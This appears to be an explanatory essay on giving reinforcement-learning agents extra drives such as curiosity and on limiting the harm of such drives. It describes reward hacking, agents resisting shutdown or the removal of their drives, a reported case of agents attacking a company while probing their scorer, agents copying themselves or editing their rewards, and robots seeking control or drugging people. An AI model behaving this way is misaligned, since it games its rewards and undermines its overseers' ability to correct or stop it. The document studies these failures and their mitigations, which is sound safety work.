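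A drive to avoid unpredictable places can sometimes be more useful than curiosity. In another experiment, the grid contained a dark room with two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept going in and out on the same side because it predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a large penalty for visiting places that the agent predicted badly. With this reward, the agent walked around the dark room and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 when it was rewarded only for eating. An agent that avoided the room could eat at most about 90.3.

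A useful drive can also become harmful if the agent has too much of it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a grid with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it right after opening the box. They tried 54,000 reward functions and counted how much food the agent ate with each.

The best reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. This was especially useful when the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps. An agent rewarded for opening boxes learned how to get to them during this time, so it already knew how when the food appeared. But some other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, and it ate less because it didn't stop to eat what was inside.

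In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the drive because it raised U. If you try 54,000 reward functions and keep the best, you should expect it to be related to the task. So the experiments show that giving an agent a goal different from your own can be sensible, but they don't show that an arbitrary goal would work.

### An agent with a television

The surprise agent scored only 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the agent with no bonus scored 2,497. Burda and colleagues watched the surprise agent play and found that it went back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near the boundary between two rooms can't predict whether its next step will take it across. The result remains hard to predict however long the agent stays there, so its bonus never runs out.

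This is a case of the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for surprise finds a television showing static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as a reward. It soon became clear that random events would trap such an agent, so he turned to rewarding learning progress instead.

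In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in their maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents learned to reach the goal every time if the experiment ran for long enough.

The novelty bonus was supposed to avoid this problem, because the random network always gives the same numbers for the same picture. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries a television through a maze and can watch it at any time. An agent with the novelty bonus still got its largest bonuses from the television, perhaps because every new burst of static is a picture it has never seen. An agent with no bonus ignored the television, and only one of the curious agents did better than it, by a moderate amount.

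Static turns curiosity into a drive that never satiates, whereas a new room stops being interesting once the agent has explored it.

How much weight an agent gives to future rewards also matters. When Burda and colleagues increased the weight their novelty-seeking agent gave to points far in the future, its score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose greatly. Its score fell when they also increased the weight it gave to novelty far in the future.

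Even their successful agent behaved oddly once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest it did this because dangerous situations are hard to get into and therefore rare in its experience. The habit did little harm in a game that restarts after every death, but would be worrying in a robot.

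Burda and colleagues knew that their agents had a curiosity drive because they had built it in. Inferring one from behaviour is much harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the scorer in their evaluation worked. This doesn't establish a curiosity drive, because an agent pursuing only a high score would also have reason to learn how the scorer worked.

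### Rewards for getting closer

Designers often add a reward for progress when an agent would otherwise take too long to find its goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. As Marklund and colleagues describe the experiment, the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on the part of each lap that brought it closer. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the problem, and designers now know ways to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best.

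In a 2016 experiment with a boat-racing game, the designers wanted the agent to finish its laps quickly but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without completing a lap.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, gives a general account of such failures. A state's reward is what the agent gets while in that state, and its value also includes what the agent can expect to get afterwards. Standing in a queue for ice cream has a low reward but a high value, because ice cream comes next. If someone paid you to stand in the queue, you might let everyone else go first so that you could stay in it longer.

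Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two. In their three-state example, a modest reward for staying in the intermediate state kept the agent from going on to the goal, worth M. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, so a full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average, and Marklund and colleagues give the best possible average reward per step as

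ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

An agent that stays in the intermediate state gets −1 per step, so its loss per step is this average plus 1. With M at 1,000 and ε at 1/1,000, the loss is about 2, as before. Raising M to 100,000 with the same ε increases the loss to about 101.

A small change is enough to cause this. The agent stays in the intermediate state if its reward there is above εM/(1 + ε), which is just under 1 when M is 1,000. A designer could raise the reward from −1 to 0.9 without seeing any harm, but would lose everything by raising it to 1. In this example, the intermediate state's value is about 997 higher than the common state's, so a mixture of 99.7% reward and 0.3% value would be enough to keep the agent there.

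Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment so sensitive:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Marklund and colleagues also explain why a designer might conflate reward and value without meaning to. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A system that learns rewards from people's choices often can't tell which. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge a single step partly by what they expect to follow, but the system assumes they judge only the reward, then with unlimited data the system will learn the value plus a constant. If people compare longer sequences of steps, it will learn a mixture of reward and value.

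The proof covers an idealised model of how people choose, and the paper reports no new experiments with trained agents. But the result is consistent with a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. An agent can complete the level only once, because that ends the game, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely.

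Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist with the same problem. Therapists treat people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the system receives a reward whenever a patient resists for a minute, it might keep asking for one minute. A patient who recovers stops coming and provides no more rewards. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

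In another example, the designers want an agent to shut down, and the agent learns to value steps towards shutting down. It may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

### How could anyone test an unrelated drive?

None of these experiments used a drive that was strictly uncorrelated with the task. Novelty and points are correlated in most video games because designers arrange them that way. Sorg and colleagues looked for drives that helped with the task, and the designers of the bicycle and boat race experiments chose rewards they thought would help. The television is the closest case, since static is unrelated to the goal's location. But the same bonus also rewarded the agent for exploring the maze, which helped it find the goal, so the drive as a whole was related to the task.

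The experiments also combine two effects that the theory keeps apart, since a bonus changes both what an agent learns and what it prefers once it has learned. The novelty-seeking agent's 8,152 points are the net result of both. It may have learned much more than the agent without a bonus, then lost some points by playing with skulls. An experimenter could separate the effects by training an agent with the bonus, removing the bonus, and letting the agent adjust before testing it again. The score would probably rise if the agent had kept what it learned, but it might fall if the agent stopped exploring too early.

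An unrelated drive would be easy to test directly. Suppose an experimenter builds many mazes, places the goal in each at random and tosses a coin to decide which tiles to colour red. One agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Another receives the same reward plus λ for every step it spends on a red tile. Because the colours are independent of the goal, any difference between the agents must come from the drive rather than from a hidden connection with the task.

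The result would still depend on λ, the discount rate and the length of the game. Suppose an agent starts on a red tile, 20 steps from the goal, with no other red tiles on the way, and discounts rewards by 1% per step. The goal is then worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82, and staying on the tile forever is worth 100λ. At λ = 0.008, an ideal agent walks straight to the goal, as it would without the drive, but at λ = 0.009 it never leaves the tile. If the game ended after 100 steps and the agent didn't discount future rewards, it could stand on the tile for 80 steps and still reach the goal, so its designer would be worse off only if she cared how soon it got there.

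A real agent would also have to learn all this. The red tiles might help by drawing it into rooms it would otherwise have missed, or they might equally keep it near the start, so that it never found the goal. We can't tell from the existing experiments which effect would be more common, because their bonuses were for novelty or progress, which are much more useful for finding a way through a maze than the colour of the floor. We also can't learn much from them about adding such a reward to a large language model, which will have been trained on a lot of text about keys, doors and mazes before its first attempt.

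## How can designers limit the harm of an extra drive?

A designer who adds a curiosity bonus usually wants the agent to learn more, not to keep jumping over skulls after it has learned the game. Some methods try to keep the learning while avoiding this behavior, and others limit the damage an agent can do, whatever drives it ends up with.

### Fading the drive out

The simplest plan is to begin training with U + λD and then lower λ to zero. Byrnes's idea of switching curiosity off in a mature agent is one such plan, and robotics researchers already use similar schedules. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews systems in which extra rewards dominate early training and the task counts for more as the robot improves. In one of them, a "teacher" program adjusts the extra rewards to suit the ability of a "student". Its developers report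 better results than with hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in driving a real vehicle off-road.

Once λ is zero, the reward no longer favours D. But as Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025), many agents judge plans by a learned value function rather than by the reward itself. This function estimates future rewards and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, many people avoid an addictive drug they have never tried, although their innate reward system would reward them for taking it. Some alcoholics change their own rewards to fit their learned values by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. An agent that had learned to value discovery might likewise try to stop its designers from removing its curiosity.

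How long a learned value lasts depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 1 from every unexplored room, because it used to get a bonus there. Each time it enters one and gets nothing, it lowers its estimate by a tenth, so the estimate is 0.35 after ten rooms and below 0.1 after 22. A taste for novelty may therefore wear off by itself, because it leads the robot to keep testing its estimate. A learned fear lasts longer. If the designers had punished the robot for going near the stairs and then stopped, it would still avoid the stairs and so never learn that the punishment had ended.

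Disappointment comes too late if the agent can't undo what it has done. Byrnes gives the examples of an agent that copies itself to an outside computer and one that edits its own reward function.

The designers also have to decide how long the agent should keep revising its values. If they stop the revision when they remove the bonus, the agent keeps whatever love of novelty it has acquired. If they let the revision continue, its motives will fit the reward more and more closely, including the reward's mistakes. Byrnes calls these problems under-sculpting and over-sculpting, and thinks that stopping all revision at a fixed time is too crude. He suggests that the human brain instead revises its model of other people's feelings only when people are present, so a man doesn't unlearn his concern for his friends while they are away.

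### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives every state a number, called its potential. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number just below 1. The agent values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now.

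Over three steps, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the total is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so every policy gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it. The drive therefore has a range of zero in the earlier limit on the loss.

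For example, suppose a robot in a kitchen has to fetch the post from the front door. The designer gives the kitchen a potential of 10 and the hall a potential of 20, and γ is 0.9. Going to the hall earns 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. Coming back earns 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11, which counts as −9.9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns −1.9. Staying in the kitchen for two steps earns −1 and then −0.9, which is also −1.9. So the robot can't gain extra reward by pacing back and forth, the way the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

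In tasks that end, the final potential also mustn't depend on the agent's last action, as Bahrpeyma explains, so designers usually set it to zero in every final state. Otherwise the agent would have a reason to finish in a state with a high potential, whether or not it had done its job.

Ng and his colleagues also proved that, among bonuses that depend only on the move from one state to the next, this is the only form that is safe in every environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment.

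An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't have this form. The agent gets it on entering an unfamiliar room and doesn't lose it on leaving, so an agent that tours ten new rooms earns more than one that goes straight to its goal. The bonus also depends on what the agent has already seen, shrinking as the agent revisits a room, so no fixed potential could reproduce it.

Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, show how to convert any bonus, including one for novelty, into an extended potential form for tasks that end. The potential is the total bonus the agent can expect from then on. Because the converted bonuses add up to the same amount for every policy, the agent loses by the end any extra it gained along the way. They conclude that an agent that has settled on an optimal policy can't exploit the bonus.

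A perfect planner would ignore such a bonus, so the bonus is hardly a drive. It can only help an agent that is still learning. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for one standard learning algorithm, the bonus works like giving the agent Φ as its first guess about how good each state is. A good guess saves a lot of searching, but a bad one can mislead the agent for a long time, because the theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that a real agent will find it.

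Designers have to be careful when fading out a bonus of this kind. Suppose the designer halves the bonus just after the robot reaches the hall. The robot has already earned 8 but now loses only 4.95 by going back, so the round trip earns 3.05. Staying in the kitchen for the same two steps earns −1.45, so pacing becomes the better choice. The cancellation works again if the designer lowers the potential instead of the bonus, and uses the same potential for a state when the robot leaves it as she used when the robot arrived. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2012.

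Many designers would prefer to adjust a bonus by watching whether it helps. Among methods that add a changing bonus to the task reward, Bahrpeyma found none that does this and also provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The two aims are compatible, and a method that achieves both may exist outside those the review covers.

### Drives that stop or wait their turn

A drive that the agent can satisfy completely does little harm even when the agent has a huge budget, as in the earlier case of a drive that counted only the first five units. A designer can build such a drive by capping D, but the cap has to apply to the agent's whole life rather than to each step.

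One reader of *Reward Function Design* proposes a smoother cap, with the agent's reward w passing through a function like

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

which rises towards 1 and levels off. The reader thinks this makes it trivial to prevent an agent from exploiting errors in its reward. The function does make an agent cautious. With α = 1, a certain reward of 2 is worth 0.86, while an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only 0.50. But the agent still prefers a certain 10 to a certain 2, because the function keeps rewards in the same order. If it can cheat its way to the highest reward without any risk, it will.

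Designers can limit the harm of a drive D by applying the bounded function to it before adding it to U. The agent then loses at most λ in U, however far it pursues the drive.

Some drives come back after the agent has satisfied them. A man who has just had lunch isn't hungry, but he still wants a full pantry. Similarly, an agent whose curiosity returns every morning has a reason to secure a lifelong supply of interesting things.

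A designer can also use the drive only to break ties, like the postman who chose the route with more cats. This could work well at the start of training. An agent that has never found a reward in its maze rates every action the same, so it can explore anywhere out of curiosity. Once it finds a reward, though, its actions are no longer tied, so it stops exploring. It may settle for a small reward near the entrance and never discover the large one.

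Exact ties are also rare if U is measured finely, so a designer might allow near ties instead. Suppose that at each corner the postman will take any route within ten seconds of the quickest. He loses at most ten seconds each time, but if he makes 300 such choices a day, he could lose 50 minutes. It would be safer to allow him ten seconds for the whole round.

### Curiosity as a calculation

Designers may be able to leave out the drive and let the agent look for information when it expects this to help, like the driver who read the traffic report. In general, the value of an observation is

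E[max E(U | action, observation)] − max E(U | action),

where each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is what the agent expects if it observes and then chooses, and the second is what it expects if it chooses now. The difference can't be negative, since the agent can always ignore what it sees. It should look if the difference is greater than the cost of looking.

Suppose the robot in the burning house can carry Byrnes out through the front door in 60 seconds. The back door would take only 20 seconds, but there is a 70% chance that it is closed, and checking takes 5 seconds. If the robot checks, the rescue takes 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 53 seconds on average, so it should check. Watching how Byrnes behaves when he is on fire wouldn't change its route, so it has no reason to watch.

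The agent's expectations may be wrong, though. Checking saves time only if the chance of an open back door is above one in eight. A robot that puts the chance at one in twenty won't check, so it won't discover its mistake. Beginners have the worst estimates, which is why Byrnes thinks they need a drive to get started.

An agent may also undervalue facts that are only useful together. If a safe's combination is split between two drawers, an agent that values one observation at a time won't open either drawer, because neither half opens the safe by itself. It would have to value both observations together, and the number of such groups soon becomes enormous as more observations become possible.

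### Choosing from the top of a trusted list

If a designer can't be sure what drives an agent has, she can limit how hard it optimises. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for this purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) gives her example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. If the agent maximises a utility function that doesn't mention market crashes, it won't care whether it causes one.

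A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks these actions by its utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the top 1% of the trader's possible actions.

Let P(a) be the probability that the trusted source takes an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under P and 1 under Q, so each of them becomes 1/q times as likely. The others become impossible. Therefore Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

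Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)h(a).

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trader's ideas would do 10 units of harm and the others none. The expected harm from one of his ideas is then 0.001. If q = 0.01, in the worst case all the harmful ideas are in the top hundredth. The quantilizer then picks a harmful idea 1 time in 100, for an expected harm of 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know which ideas are harmful or why the utility function ranks them highly. The cause could be a missing value, a curiosity drive or a mistake.

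The price is weaker performance. If the scores of the trader's ideas are normally distributed, the quantilizer's average score is as follows:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the trader's | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in q allows ten times as much harm but improves the score by less than the previous cut. If harm and score are in the same units, then of these four values, the guaranteed score minus harm is highest at q = 0.01, where it is about 2.6, compared with about 2.4 at q = 0.001.

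The bound is useless if the trusted people often do the harmful thing themselves. Suppose one rescuer in fifty stops to film the fire. With q = 0.01, filming could become a hundred times as common, so the quantilizer might always film. If its utility function gives enough weight to curiosity, the top hundredth of its actions will all be filming. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives a reason to hope this won't happen. Someone who teaches an agent may leave some failures out of its reward function, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

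Repeated choices weaken the protection. Suppose a disaster requires two bad decisions in a row, and the trader makes each one once in 1,000 times, causing a disaster once in a million. A quantilizer that makes each decision separately with q = 0.01 may make each mistake once in ten times, causing a disaster once in a hundred. A designer could instead apply q once to whole plans, but would then need a trusted source of them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the harm from the others.

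The same arithmetic limits the good an agent can do. If only one in a billion of a chemist's ideas would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will suggest a cure at most once in ten million attempts. A designer who wants discoveries that people would almost never make can't rely on a quantilizer to find them.

*Quantilization*, a wiki entry, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. This may be too pessimistic for language models. Picking the best of n answers makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so best-of-100 has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The harder problem is finding a source of answers or actions that is rarely harmful. Cross and colleagues think their results favour designs like quantilizers over relying only on pre-release tests of an agent, because even a very accurate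 test can miss a catastrophic value function.

### An agent made of drives

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an agent whose motivation comes entirely from innate drives. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a module called the intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's discomfort at each moment. The agent learns to predict this discomfort and plans to keep it low over the long run.

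LeCun suggests that the module could include pain, hunger for electricity and, in a robot with legs, a drive to stand up. He adds curiosity so that the agent meets many kinds of situations. Other drives would make the agent enjoy people's company and praise, and dislike their pain. Neither training nor anyone outside could change the module. He thinks this would keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

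This agent maximises a sum of drives that doesn't include its designers' utility function U, so the designers are relying on its social drives to be a good enough substitute.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that drives such as hunger and curiosity can give a machine reasons to seek control. A robot that gets hungry has a reason to make sure that nobody can refuse to recharge it, and a curious one has a reason to make sure that nobody can keep it from interesting things. He doubts that designers could solve this by leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity, because they may need curiosity, and even a wish to design a better solar cell gives an agent reasons to seek control. Nor does he think it would be enough to treat the machines well. People with these drives are often lovely colleagues, but they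 usually have kindness as well. Sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and good treatment doesn't make them kind.

LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes then tries to work out how they would function. He imagines people watching video from a robot's cameras and scoring each frame from 1 to 10 for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The designers train a network to predict these scores, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost module. The robot could then get nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

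The robot might not think of this, or might not want to do it. Byrnes's wider point is that the frozen network has to score new scenes correctly, and the part that evaluates plans has to predict those scores correctly, in situations neither was trained on. The robot will also search for whatever gets the best scores. It might find that films of happy people please it, start making its own, and discover that a certain strange texture pleases it more than any real person does. Freezing the network would only preserve this error. One commenter adds that an agent can leave the module alone and still control what reaches it. For example, an agent that dislikes seeing pain can arrange for the pain to happen where it won't see it.

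Another commenter replies that the module would receive the agent's own representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes agrees that this might help the network cope with new scenes, but he thinks it would make the scoring harder. People would have to judge how the agent was thinking about a scene from a representation that they can't read and that keeps changing as the agent learns. A third commenter proposes that the agent predict how people today, properly informed and free from manipulation, would judge the future it intends to bring about. Byrnes accepts that LeCun's sketch could be improved in many ways, but he says nobody has a proposal that gives strong reason to expect a safe result.

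Byrnes also claims that LeCun's version would almost certainly produce an AI that wants to kill us. This is harder to accept, because he had to guess most of the details. His claim that the problem is unsolved doesn't depend on those guesses. People are some evidence that a solution exists. He estimates that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but nobody knows what those lines are.

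### Writing a drive for kindness

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximise it. The choice of reward matters, because AlphaZero would have become just as good at losing if its designers had reversed its reward. It is also difficult. In Byrnes's example, a designer wants to punish an AI for lying, but the punishment only happens when somebody notices the lie, so she is punishing it for getting caught. One commenter says that developers of language models use more elaborate rewards, in which another model judges answers against written principles, but have no real field of reward design either.

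*Reward Function Design* calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the outside world. Byrnes thinks nearly all rewards in the research literature are behaviorist, and that such rewards will eventually lead a capable agent to misbehave in secret. A reward for curiosity is one of the few exceptions, because it depends on what the agent knows. He thinks human compassion is another. If you press a button that hurts someone far away, you feel bad whenever you think about it, even if nobody ever finds out.

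His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers two drives that designers might copy from people. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when other people think well of you, and by extension when you imagine that they would. He would leave out the corresponding drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to provoke enemies.

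Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because the surest way to make everyone happy may be to drug them. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would restrain the agent by making it proud to be honest and to respect people's wishes. He worries about three ways this could fail:

- The agent might feel no sympathy for people, or feel so much for teddy bears that it spends resources on them that people need.
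- It might be honest only while there is some chance of getting caught, and a superintelligent agent might have no such chance.
- Its wish for universal bliss might slowly win, for example by shifting social norms until people accepted the drugs.

Byrnes answers the second worry by pointing out that some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, and very few try to brainwash the character into admiring them. So pride doesn't always depend on what anyone will really find out.

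He answers the third by arguing that very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be about right. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The school cook switched abruptly from ignoring her copper pans to polishing them all week, which shows that there may be no useful strength in between.

Byrnes suggests that something close to curiosity could make an agent more trustworthy. If designers reward an agent for one person's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest to that person, because all of its rewards have that in common. Byrnes would rather start with a delight in understanding things and a dislike of confusion. He thinks these drives have led some people, including himself, to admire those who explain things clearly, and so to take pride in being honest and sharing what they know. If an agent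 developed the same way, the drives would support its designers' aims, although they were unrelated to those aims at first.

The evidence for this is mostly introspection. Byrnes is unsure how the process works in people, and one speaker in his imaginary dialogue calls the plan a "Rube Goldberg" contraption that may fail when faced with new technology or great power. Nobody has yet tested the plan in an artificial agent.

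An agent may not need human-like drives to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that its motivations only have to produce safe behaviour together on the inputs it actually encounters that give it an opportunity to go rogue. This would be a more modest task for designers than reproducing human kindness. But the essay concedes that an agent with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motivations happen not to rule out.
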